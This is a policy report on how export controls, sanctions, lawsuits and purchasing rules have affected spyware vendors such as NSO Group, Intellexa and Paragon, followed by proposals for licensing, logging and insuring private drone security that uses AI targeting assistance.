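| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a rule that would ration advanced chips across most of the world |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will scrap the Biden rule, two days before companies have to comply |
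| July and August 2025 | It agrees to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue |
| September 2025 | It extends the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed parties, then suspends this in November for a year under a truce with China |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia can sell China the much stronger H200 if the government receives 25% |
| January 2026 | BIS replaces its presumption of refusal for the H200 with case-by-case review |

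Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December 2025, the same day that prosecutors in Texas made public a smuggling case involving H200s. A company that spends money on compliance will reasonably wonder whether the rule will still be in force when the investigation ends.

### Software and services

Spyware is harder to control than AI chips, which are physical objects with serial numbers in a market dominated by one company, Nvidia. No single company dominates the spyware market, and a vendor can send its software to a customer over an encrypted connection in minutes. American and European law both treat this as an export, but it doesn't pass through customs. Enforcement therefore has to begin with bank records, company emails and samples of the code, as it did with FinFisher.

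Spyware customers need a constant supply of new exploits and technical help from their suppliers because Apple and Google keep repairing the flaws that spyware relies on. A government that cannot stop the first delivery can still stop this support, which should make the product much less useful within months. Facial recognition is harder to control after delivery because a program that a police force runs on its own servers can keep matching faces for years without an update. Anyone can also download free versions, which export rules generally exempt because they are already public.

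Export controls are also harder to apply to remote services. A company can keep its software at home and let a foreign police force log in, or rent out restricted chips in a data centre in a third country. American rules have generally not treated renting computing power as an export of the chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control such access. The EU regulation covers some technical assistance linked to listed items, but to enforce it officials would still have to find out that a customer had opened an account.

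### Do sellers and buyers get around the rules?

A common objection is that companies will move to wherever the rules are weakest. FinFisher moved only on paper, and German prosecutors could still act because its managers had stayed in Munich. Circles moved its operations from Cyprus to Bulgaria and obtained licences. Officials in 27 countries apply the same EU regulation, so a company can find more lenient officials without leaving the EU. Moving further away is harder, since engineers have to relocate and some customers prefer a European supplier. Relocation is less effective against the Entity List, which restricts a company's purchases wherever it is based, though a new company under another name can buy parts until officials notice.

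Another objection is that if one supplier refuses, another will sell. Spyware customers do buy from more than one supplier. Mexico, for example, bought from both Hacking Team and NSO Group, the Israeli maker of Pegasus that BIS put on the Entity List in 2021. When Sandvine leaves a country, the government there can still buy Chinese equipment. Still, replacing a supplier takes time and money, and a worse product may miss some targets. The objection is strongest for ordinary cameras and facial recognition, where many companies offer similar products, and weaker for tools that break into the newest phones, which few companies can make.

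The most serious objection to export controls is that governments grant licences to their friends, or to whoever is useful to them, and the cases support it. Bulgaria and Poland approved sales that their own human rights criteria should at least have put in doubt, and Circles is registered to export from Bulgaria until 2028. The United States licensed Vectus Global's work in Haiti, and Trump traded chip licences for a share of the revenue. Sandvine's promise to concentrate on democracies does not rule out abuse, because elected governments in Greece, Poland and Spain have faced spyware scandals of their own. Export controls also give power to licensing officials, and a victim abroad usually has no right to see their decisions or challenge them.

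## What have sanctions, lawsuits and purchasing bans done to sellers of spyware and surveillance systems?

Sanctions, lawsuits and purchasing bans mostly affect a company after it has sold something, whereas export controls apply before a sale. Spyware makers have probably faced more of these after-sale measures than any other private sellers of coercive capabilities. Since 2021 the United States has blacklisted several of these companies, courts in California and Athens have ruled against two of them, and 27 governments have signed a code of practice, but researchers still find the spyware Pegasus on people's phones.

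AI has played little part in spyware so far. Spyware gets into a phone through flaws in the phone's software or by tricking the owner into opening a link, and a person chooses whose phone to target.

### NSO Group on the Entity List

NSO Group, founded in Israel in 2010, makes Pegasus, which can take over a phone without the owner tapping on anything. In 2019 a buyout backed by the private equity firm Novalpina valued the company at about $1 billion. In July 2021 a group of journalists and researchers reported on a list of about 50,000 phone numbers that Pegasus customers may have wanted to target. That November the US Commerce Department added NSO to its Entity List.

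Within weeks of the listing, the rating agency Moody's said that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. In 2022 the American defence company L3Harris ended talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. NSO dismissed about 100 of its 700 staff that year. Its chief executive later testified that the company had lost $12 million in 2024 and had about $5 million left in the bank.

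The listing was not the only cause. Much of the debt came from the buyout. Also in November 2021, Israel cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37, according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. American pressure may have contributed to the cut, but the cut still makes the effect of the listing hard to isolate.

In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors had put in tens of millions of dollars and taken control. Israeli reports named the film producer Robert Simonds as their leader. David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, became executive chairman the next month. NSO still works from Israel under Israeli export licences, and in June 2026 the American government still blacklisted it as a threat to national security. The new owners may have a better chance than the previous ones of persuading officials to take it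 off the blacklist.

### WhatsApp's lawsuit

Meta's WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to deliver Pegasus to more than 1,400 people in 20 countries, according to Access Now. NSO spent three years claiming the immunity that American law gives foreign governments, because its customers were governments. The Supreme Court declined to hear that argument in January 2023. NSO also said that it only supplies Pegasus and its customers operate it, but evidence from its own employees indicated that the customer enters a phone number and NSO's software does the rest. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton held NSO liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and for breaking WhatsApp's terms of service.

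In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. The compensation covered only the time that Meta's staff had spent dealing with the attack, and the people whose phones NSO's customers had entered got nothing. Hamilton then found the punitive award excessive, according to Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*. She cut it to nine times the compensation because American courts rarely allow more. The final judgment came to $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). That is less than the roughly $7 million that NSO had once charged European customers to hack 15 phones at a time, according to trial testimony.

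Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. NSO had told her that this could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction* (2025) reports that she refused to suspend the order during NSO's appeal because the company had not made a strong case that it would win. NSO was still in business a year later. It may have exaggerated, or its customers may have relied on other ways into a phone, since the order protects only WhatsApp. The appeal, which covers liability, the injunction and the damages, was still pending in May 2026, when the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed the brief described in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

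WhatsApp has found the order difficult to enforce. In June 2026 Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt over new attempts to trick users into opening malicious links, according to *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the evidence came from one Meta engineer, who had found 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO tests. Meta withheld details of its methods because spyware makers could use them to avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton rejected the request, writing that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" in limiting its evidence and that what it offered was not clear and convincing.

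Apple had dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar worry about exposing security information. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". This is probably an overstatement, because a court can restrict sensitive evidence to lawyers and independent experts. But a company would still have to trust that none of it would reach NSO's engineers.

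The injunction can't protect people whom NSO's customers attack by another route. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus that year to hack Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student movement. It was the first Pegasus infection of 2026 that the lab had confirmed forensically (Starks, 2026, *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*).

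### Intellexa: sanctions and a criminal trial

Intellexa sells Predator, a rival to Pegasus. *Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) describes it as a complex web of holding companies and vendors, so a measure against one of its companies may do little to the rest. The US Commerce Department put four of them on the Entity List in July 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury went further, imposing financial sanctions on the founder, Tal Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou and five companies. It added five people and another company that September. Even foreign banks often drop customers under such sanctions because they fear losing access to dollars.

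Predator's known servers became inactive after the first sanctions, but by September 2024 the security company Recorded Future had found new ones, apparently serving customers in Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Google warned several hundred account holders, in countries including Egypt, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, that they were likely targets of Predator. Journalists and researchers published leaked Intellexa files at the same time, including a training video which suggested that Intellexa's staff could log in remotely to customers' systems. Dilian's lawyer replied that his client had not committed any crime or "operated any cyber system in Greece or anywhere else".

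Later that month the Treasury took Hamou and two others off the sanctions list. An American official said the three had shown they had separated themselves from Intellexa. Sanctions are supposed to give people a reason to leave, so they may have worked here, but the Treasury did not publish the evidence. Eight weeks later a Greek court convicted Hamou over events from before the sanctions.

The Greek case began in March 2022, when journalist Thanasis Koukakis learned that his phone had been infected with Predator and that the national intelligence service had wiretapped him, according to Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026). That summer Nikos Androulakis, the leader of an opposition party, learned that he had also been targeted with Predator. On 26 February 2026 an Athens misdemeanour court convicted Dilian, Hamou, former Intellexa shareholder Felix Bitzios and businessman Yiannis Lavranos.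 Human Rights Watch's *Greek Court Finds Spyware Executives Guilty* (2026) lists the offences as unlawful access to information systems, violating the privacy of communications and interfering with personal data systems.

An Athens court sentenced Intellexa founder Tal Dilian and three others to eight years in prison over Greece's wiretapping scandal, but they remain free until their appeal, according to Courthouse News' *Athens court convicts four over Greece spyware saga*. Dilian wrote to ICIJ that the verdict could not be reconciled with the evidence (*Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal*, 2026). John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, told ICIJ that no spyware company executive had been sentenced to prison before. He told The Record that he expects the conviction to hurt the four even if they stay out of Greece, because banks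 will avoid them and many countries could extradite them.

No Greek official has been convicted. The Supreme Court cleared the intelligence service and politicians of wrongdoing in July 2024, and nobody has established that the service used or requested Predator, according to Media Freedom Rapid Response. But the trial judge said the four convicted businessmen appeared to have acted with "unknown third parties", possibly including intelligence officials, and sent the records to prosecutors. The more than 90 targets included politicians and senior military officers. The businessmen had little obvious reason to spy on such people themselves, and the court punished them as suppliers without identifying their customer.

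### Paragon and the American purchasing rule

Paragon Solutions, another Israeli-founded company, used to present itself as more responsible than NSO, saying it sold only to democracies. Its spyware, Graphite, gives access to messages in encrypted apps. Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed in March 2023, determines whether American agencies may use it.

The order forbids agencies to use commercial spyware in their operations if it poses a significant security or counterintelligence risk to the US government, or a significant risk that foreign governments or people will use it improperly. Use against journalists or activists abroad counts as evidence of the risk of improper use. The order does not ban other commercial spyware.

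US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with the American branch of Paragon, a spyware company, on 27 September 2024. The Biden administration suspended the contract on 8 October to check whether it complied with the president's executive order on commercial spyware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon*. That December, several outlets reported that AE Industrial Partners, a Florida investment firm, had bought Paragon for $500 million. In January 2025, WhatsApp warned about 90 users, including an Italian journalist, that Paragon's Graphite spyware had targeted them. Paragon stopped working with the Italian government soon afterwards. ICE reactivated its contract in August 2025.

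EFF argues that American ownership let ICE get around the order. The sale makes it less likely that a foreign company could use Graphite to spy on American officials. But the rule about improper use by foreign customers applies regardless of who owns the seller, and the evidence of such use had grown since the contract was suspended. An explanation from the government would help, but when 404 Media sued for the documents, ICE blacked out nearly everything, citing trade secrets and law enforcement records (*We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract*).

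ICE has told members of Congress that it used Paragon's tools in drug trafficking cases, according to Access Now. It closed the contract in January 2026, and in May the Department of Homeland Security said ICE had no current relationship with the company (Wyoming Public Media, *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions*, 2026). A July letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) still included requests for the contract, the suspension order and any reports the executive order requires.

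The order delayed ICE for more than ten months, but it leaves the decision to the agencies that want the product, and a president can revoke it. Agencies also may not know what they have bought. In 2023 the New York Times reported that a contractor had obtained an NSO phone-tracking tool for the FBI under a contract signed days after NSO went on the Entity List. The FBI ended the contract and said it had not known the tool was NSO's.

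### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to get governments to agree on rules for what they call commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, which include spyware, hackers for hire and trade in software flaws. Its Code of Practice for States, adopted in April 2025, is voluntary. UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) asks governments, among other things, to:

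- consider the risk of repression when they license exports, and tie each licence to a specific user and a lawful purpose;
- look for ways to exclude irresponsible vendors from government purchasing;
- record who authorises the use of a tool, and let a court, parliament or other independent body review it;
- find ways to impose costs on people who take part in abuse, for example through prosecution or travel restrictions;
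- provide procedures for victims who seek redress.

Many of the Pall Mall code's commitments are only to "explore opportunities". *Next phase of Pall Mall Process begins*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, points out that the code does not forbid governments from buying high-risk spyware. Paulus (2025), in *Tackling the Proliferation of Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, notes that the code's definition of irresponsible use does not settle how to treat practices that are legal at home but violate human rights. She also warns that approving "responsible" purchases could increase demand, and that a future government may not keep its predecessor's promises.

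Twenty-seven countries now support the code, including the United States as well as Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland, whose governments have had spyware scandals. Israel and India, home to important vendors, have stayed out, and so has Spain. British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought such tools (Panagiotopoulos, 2026, *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*), so most buyers have not endorsed the code.

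On 11 November 2026 the Pall Mall Process produced guidelines for companies as well. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 14 of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed them. The guidelines ask companies to vet customers, build in safeguards, stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk, and "consider" remedies for victims. They carry no penalties, and governments are expected to apply pressure through what they buy and license. That could influence a vendor that depends on French or American customers, but it gives little reason for restraint to one that sells mainly to governments outside the process. Human rights groups said the guidelines fall short, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026).

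A study by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a non-governmental organisation, found little evidence that signatories to the code had changed how they handle these tools. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026) cites the study and notes that spyware companies or their infrastructure remain in seven signatory countries, including the United States, France and Germany. The study also found that 21 of the 31 largest vendors work outside any international rules, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Israel, India, and Russia*. The first finding is a fair warning, but the presence of vendors is weak evidence that the code has failed, because it aims to regulate the market rather than close it. The code was also only about a year old. A better test would be whether signatories had refused more licences or dropped more suppliers, but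 few of them publish enough to tell.

The organisers answer that they are moving quickly because of "high international demand". They hold quarterly workshops to help signatories carry out the code, and they plan to monitor progress. The French foreign ministry said that a voluntary code is not optional, because a government's word to its peers is a commitment. But the code for states has no procedure for dealing with a government that breaks its commitment. Paulus told Panagiotopoulos she thought governments were unlikely to volunteer for such a procedure, because many consider these tools important to national security.

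NSO has already tried to benefit from the Pall Mall Process by promoting its contribution in a January transparency report, and critics accused it of whitewashing its reputation, according to TechNadu's *Spyware Vendor’s Pall Mall Claims Trigger Civil Society Backlash*. Diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that the process will not consult companies that are under sanctions or facing legal proceedings in participating countries. If they keep to that, the process at least gives vendors a reason to stay off the blacklists.

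### Can victims sue or prosecute the seller?

WhatsApp could sue in California because the attack went through its own servers. Most victims of surveillance by a foreign state have no such connection, so some have tried to hold the seller responsible as an accomplice.

Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government persecutes, sued the American company Cisco Systems in 2011. They alleged that it had developed surveillance technology that helped the Chinese authorities identify and arrest them. They relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over some breaches of international law. A federal appeals court let parts of the case go ahead in 2023, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against them on 23 June 2026 (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action*, 2026).

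In 2004 the Court had left open the possibility that judges could recognise a few new kinds of claim under the statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that judges have no power to do so and that the Court would now "close the door", according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026). Judges therefore cannot create a claim for helping someone else break international law either. One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, but the Court held that the law does not cover people who aid torture. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of using the separation of powers as a reason to overturn precedent, according to Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Cisco Systems v. Doe* (2026).

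The Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cisco were true. Congress could still pass a law that makes sellers liable, and claims under other statutes remain possible. Journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, are suing NSO under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and an appeals court revived their case in 2025. But that law covers breaking into computers, so it would not help someone whom the police located using lawfully installed cameras or network equipment.

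France has instead used criminal law. In 2007 the French company Amesys sold Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system for monitoring internet traffic. After rebels took Tripoli in 2011, reporters found the company's name in an abandoned surveillance centre, and human rights groups filed a complaint in Paris. Another complaint followed in 2017 against Nexa Technologies, a successor company that had sold a similar system to Egypt and later joined Intellexa's alliance of vendors. Judges have to decide whether the sellers were accomplices to torture, which requires that they knew what they were helping with.

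In June 2021, ten years after the first complaint, investigating judges charged a former head of Amesys over Libya and three Nexa managers over Egypt. According to French press reports, an appeal court cancelled the Nexa charges the following year but let the Libyan case continue. The French complaints still got further than the Cisco plaintiffs did, and French investigators, unlike private plaintiffs, can search offices and seize contracts. The Greek prosecution went faster, partly because it concerned illegal access to phones in Greece, so prosecutors did not have to prove what a foreign police force did afterwards.

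### What changed and what only moved

*Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) describes a database of the spyware market kept by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, which updated it in 2025. The table compares the database's counts with the prices investors paid and the numbers of people whom technology companies identified as targets.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
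| Companies, investors and individuals in the database | 435 in 42 countries, up to 2023 | 561 in 46 countries, up to 2024 |
| American investors in the database | 11 | 31 |
| Value of leading vendors | NSO: about $1 billion in 2019 | NSO: control for tens of millions in 2025; Paragon: $500 million in 2024 |
| Known targets of one vendor's spyware | Pegasus: more than 1,400 in 2019 | Graphite: about 90 by January 2025; Predator: several hundred by December 2025 |

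The market has not shrunk, though some of the growth in the database comes from better research. NSO's value collapsed, but investors paid well for a rival with a cleaner reputation. American rules did not stop American investment in the industry, because an Entity List entry restricts a company's supplies, not investment in it. The figures for targets are weak evidence of the trend, since they come from different companies at different times and count only detected attacks.

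Estimates of the market's total size are even less reliable. The Ukrainian study estimates it at more than $55 billion in 2025 and projects about $169 billion by 2033. NSO's revenue was roughly $243 million in 2020, when it was the best-known seller in the world, so the estimate must include much more than spyware for governments.

Sanctions, lawsuits and purchasing bans seem to have had some real effects. Spyware executives now risk prison, and lenders know they can lose their money if a vendor is blacklisted. The prospect of sales to the US government also gives vendors a reason to avoid scandal, as long as the government enforces its purchasing ban. But much of the business has only moved to new owners and companies, as when Hacking Team's business continued as Memento Labs. Intellexa's customers also kept using Predator after the sanctions.

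Government demand explains most of that persistence. Chatham House (2024) notes that many states buy intrusion tools because they cannot or do not want to develop their own, and the Dutch institute Clingendael argues in *Curbing the proliferation of commercial spyware starts at the demand-side* that controls should begin with the buyers. NSO told members of the European Parliament in 2022 that it had sold Pegasus to 14 EU countries. The FBI bought a licence to test it. Governments that want to keep such tools for their own police have little interest in ending their sale. But demand does not determine which companies survive, and one US listing did NSO more harm than years of bad publicity.

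Buyers themselves rarely face consequences. European victims spend years in court while governments invoke national security, according to *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026). Poland is a partial exception, after a change of government. Prosecutors investigating the use of Pegasus under the previous government have charged nine people, according to *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026). Tusk also alleged that NSO had access to the data that Pegasus collected, which the company has long denied. If he is right, Poland's security services exposed their own investigations to a foreign company, a risk that may concern even governments that care little about journalists' privacy.

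## What would workable oversight of private AI-enabled force require?

Governments have tried most of the available levers on private force, and each tends to fail in a recognisable way. Four tests help to predict the failure before anyone relies on a lever:

1. Authority: does someone with power over the company hold the lever?
2. Information: can that body learn what happened?
3. Cost: does breaking the rule cost the company more than it earns?
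4. Escape: does the lever still work if the company moves abroad or changes its name?

In Haiti, for example, UN monitors had information without authority, and the US State Department had authority that it did not visibly use.

An invented case makes the tests easier to apply. A security company with its head office in one country (the home country) guards a copper mine in another (the mining country). Its drones come from a manufacturing country, and its software runs on servers in a hosting country. At night the software detects people near the fence, flies a drone to them and recommends a warning, pepper balls or plastic bullets. An operator at the head office approves each shot, so this is AI assistance. One night the software flags a woman on a public footpath as an intruder. The operator, who is supervising 30 drones, approves the shot after two seconds, and a plastic bullet blinds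 her in one eye.

Some of the hardware for private AI-enabled force has already been on sale. In 2014 a company called Desert Wolf launched the Skunk, a human-piloted drone that could fire dye markers, pepper-spray pellets and plastic bullets. The Independent's *'Riot control drone' that shoots plastic bullets with 'real stopping power'* reported that Desert Wolf had already sold 25 to mining companies. The company said the drone would help "prevent another Marikana", a reference to a 2012 strike in South Africa during which 34 miners died in a clash with police. The company refused to name the buyer or say where the buyer operated, according to Australia's Mining Monthly (2014), so outsiders could not check what happened to the drones afterwards.

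### When breaking the rules pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the logic of the cost test in his 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*. A penalty deters someone who cares only about money if the chance of paying it, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain from the offence:

chance of detection and punishment × penalty > gain

In this example, which uses invented figures, a mine's security company saves $2 million a year by giving its operators 30 drones each when its licence allows only three each.

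| Situation | Chance per year | Penalty the company can pay | Expected cost | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest fine, few inspections | 10% | $10 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Fine three times as large | 10% | $30 million | $3 million | No |
| Same large fine, but the company owns only $3 million | 10% | $3 million | $0.3 million | Yes |
| The same poor company, with compulsory logs and reports | 75% | $3 million | $2.25 million | No |

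Raising the fine and raising the chance of detection are equivalent only in theory, because a company can keep its assets elsewhere and a fine above what it owns adds no deterrence. Research on crime also favours detection. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of punishment, and NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research arm of the US Justice Department, calls it "vastly more powerful". Most of this research concerns individuals who commit ordinary crimes. A company may weigh a large fine more carefully than a burglar weighs a long sentence, but raising the fine still has no effect once it exceeds the company's assets.

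Penalties can also be lower than the price of a single sale, as in WhatsApp's case against NSO.

The calculation applies to the decision to give one person 30 drones, but not to a mistake the operator makes in two seconds, because nobody chose to make it. Penalties for the company should therefore depend partly on staffing and training, which inspectors can check before anyone is hurt.

### Five levers at the mine

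| Lever | Authority | Information | Cost | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence from the mining country | Yes | Only with inspectors or logs | High if the company needs the site | Hard, because the rule covers whoever flies there |
| Contract with the mine owner | Yes | Good, if the contract gives access to records | High if the owner would really cancel | Easy, unless the contract binds subcontractors |
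| Export control on the drones | Over the seller | Poor after delivery | Low for the security company | Possible through a reseller |
| Lawsuit by the injured woman | Yes, if a court accepts the case | Good, once she knows whom to sue | Often low | Easy if the money has moved |
| Prosecution | Yes, if the law reaches the act | Good, if other countries cooperate | High for individuals | Hard for people within reach |

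A licence from the country where the mine is located looks strong because an operator that changes its company name still needs permission to fly there. But the government may be too close to the mining company. Daily Maverick (2026) reports allegations that mining companies in the Democratic Republic of Congo have directly enlisted police and soldiers as security. A regulator in such a country might have to investigate the state's own police and soldiers.

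A mine owner can read the security company's records and cancel its contract within days. But the owner also wants intruders gone, so it may prefer not to check them. Outside pressure could still make contracts useful, because the industry is concentrated. Daily Maverick cites a tracker that found 100 allegations of human rights abuse linked to the mining of transition minerals (metals used in clean energy, such as copper and cobalt) in Africa in 2025, with ten large international companies accounting for half of them. If lenders and metal buyers persuaded those ten to adopt good contract terms, these would cover many of the sites where people report abuse.

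Export controls bind only the seller. The manufacturing country can refuse a licence for an armed drone, but the security company could buy an unarmed one and attach a launcher. The country hosting the company's servers probably has no rule that applies, because the company only rents servers there.

To sue, the woman must first find out who shot her. If she does, she may be able to sue the mine's parent company abroad. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue Vedanta in England over pollution from a copper mine run by its subsidiary. Such cases take years, and in the meantime a subsidiary with no assets can close.

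Prosecution is the measure least weakened by a company's change of name, because prosecutors can pursue individuals. Blackwater renamed itself twice after the Nisour Square killings, and four of its guards still went on trial. But prosecution is possible only if the law covers the act. *Rebuilding Iraq* (2008), a study by Congress's auditor, GAO, reports that a State Department panel said in 2007 it knew of no clear basis in American law for holding contractors accountable if they were not working for the Defense Department. In the invented case, the home country's prosecutors have an advantage because they can reach both the operator and the head office.

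### License the activity

If a government licenses only "security companies", a drone maker, a software firm or a mining company could avoid the license by describing the same work differently. It is safer to license the act, so that anyone who uses a remotely operated or automated machine to apply force to a person needs permission, whatever kind of business they run.

Switzerland already regulates security work abroad in much this way. The *Federal Act of 27 September 2013 on Private Security Services provided Abroad*, in force since 2015, makes it a crime to start such work without declaring it, punishable by up to a year in custody or a fine. *Federal Act on Private Security Services Provided Abroad (PSSA)*, from the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), explains that the law covers guarding, intelligence work, support for armed forces and several other services. The law also covers people who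 control such a company from Switzerland, so the owners of the mine's security company could not avoid it by registering a subsidiary in Dubai and staying in Zurich. It forbids direct participation in hostilities and services that the customer is likely to use in serious human rights violations.

Under the *Ordinance of 24 June 2015 on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2015), a company's declaration must list the weapons "and other means", the place, the duration, the number of people and any special risks. Officials have 14 days to decide whether to open a full review, and the company must wait for their answer. "Other means" is broad enough to cover targeting software, but a rule written for drones should explicitly require companies to list it.

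In 2025, 21 companies declared 82 activities, according to the FDFA's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Officials opened one review, down from 26 in 2019, and banned nothing. One person received a penalty for failing to declare, and inspections led to two new criminal complaints, one concerning possible participation in hostilities. Reviews may have fallen because companies have learned what officials will refuse, or because officials are looking less closely.

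The Swiss regulator's main weakness is a lack of information. The federal audit office's (EFK) *Audit of the implementation of the Federal Act on Private Security Services* (2022) notes that legislators chose to require declarations instead of licences to spare companies trouble. As a result, the regulator has no legal power to inspect a company before or after it declares. A company could therefore declare nothing, or declare that it uses pepper balls and then fire plastic bullets. Swiss arms export laws, by contrast, allow periodic checks. A law on private force could copy that power, and the UN draft instrument would be a natural way to extend it to other countries.

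### Who approved the shot, and how would anyone know?

In American drone law, responsibility is moving from the pilot to the company. Most commercial drones must now stay within the pilot's sight unless the FAA grants a waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The FAA has proposed a rule, Part 108, for routine flights over longer distances. Autonomy Global's *FAA's Proposed Part 108 Rule* describes a shift from licensing individual pilots to having companies appoint an operations supervisor with overall authority over safety and compliance. The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

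A supervisor alone is sensible for parcel deliveries, where nobody intends to hurt anyone. Armed drones need both a supervisor and a named person who approves each shot. The weapon should stay locked until that person has seen the target on live video and, where possible, given a warning. The licence should cap the number of drones per operator, since approving a shot in two seconds leaves little time for judgment. Ukraine's company-run air-defence groups are a partial precedent.

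A named operator can become a scapegoat for a manager who assigned them too many drones. The record of each shot should therefore include the operator's workload, along with the video, the time, the weapon, the result, and the software's version and recommendation.

A company could alter its own records of how it uses AI-enabled force, so the records need to be tamper-evident. Software converts each record into a short code, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone changes even one character. Each new record includes the previous record's hash, so an alteration breaks every later link in the chain. To stop the company from secretly rebuilding the whole chain, its licence should require it to send the latest hash to the regulator every day. The hash reveals nothing about the footage, but it also cannot restore deleted footage, so an independent custodian should hold an encrypted copy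 in the company's home country.

The components of a logging system for AI-enabled force already exist. Web browsers rely on public logs to expose fraudulent website certificates, and Tasers store the time and length of each trigger pull. DroneLife reports that the Skunk drone's control station had a camera and microphone pointed at the pilot because the manufacturer believed that people are less aggressive when monitored. But operators can tamper with recording devices. Some lorry drivers in the EU put a magnet on the sensor of the device that records their driving hours, and a drone operator could cover a camera. The rule should therefore treat a missing record as a breach in itself, or companies will get rid of the most damaging records.

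### Incident reports and independent investigators

After Nisour Square, the US military in Iraq cut the deadline for contractors' first written report of a serious incident from 48 hours to four, with a final report due within 96. It also required its units to investigate every serious contractor incident, including traffic accidents and assaults, not just shootings as before, and to document their findings. The State Department began fitting cameras to vehicles and put a government agent in each convoy.

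Officials told GAO that contractors fired their weapons about 60% less often after the military set up a new oversight office. GAO did not verify the figure and noted that the arrival of more American troops might have contributed to the drop. The evidence that quick reporting reduces force is suggestive at best. The stronger reason for reporting is the information it provides. Rite Aid, for example, could have found its worst errors by recording how its alerts turned out.

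A drone company should have to report every shot, injury, loss of control and complaint, and every time an operator rejected the software's recommendation as wrong. If rejections rise, the regulator could spot a problem before a plastic bullet hits anyone.

Civil aviation offers the best model for what should happen after a report. Under the international rules, accident investigators look for causes to prevent future accidents and leave blame to the courts, which makes it easier for pilots and mechanics to speak frankly. The country where the accident happened normally leads, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may send representatives. In the mine case, this approach would include the home and manufacturing countries, but the rules would have to add the hosting country.

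The mining country could be a poor choice to lead the investigation if its own police work for the mine. Aviation rules let the country where a crash happened hand the investigation to another country, as Ukraine did when the Netherlands led the investigation into the shooting-down of flight MH17 in 2014. A government with something to hide would probably refuse to do this. Investigators in the home country would then have to rely on the operator's testimony and the custodian's copy of the logs, without visiting the footpath and perhaps without meeting the woman.

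### Insurance and records for the injured

With compulsory insurance, an insurer can pay the woman even if the company has only $3 million in assets or closes. The insurer also has a reason to read the company's logs before renewing its policy. California requires private guard companies to carry at least $1 million of liability cover, and EU law requires insurance for drones above 20 kilograms.

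Liability policies usually exclude deliberate harm, so they would usually not cover an operator who meant to fire. British motor insurance has a way around this problem. If a driver runs someone down on purpose, the victim can normally still get compensation from the insurer or an industry fund, which also covers many hit-and-run cases. A similar fund could compensate people injured by unidentified drones. Companies should have to pay fines from their own money, however, because insurance would remove the deterrent.

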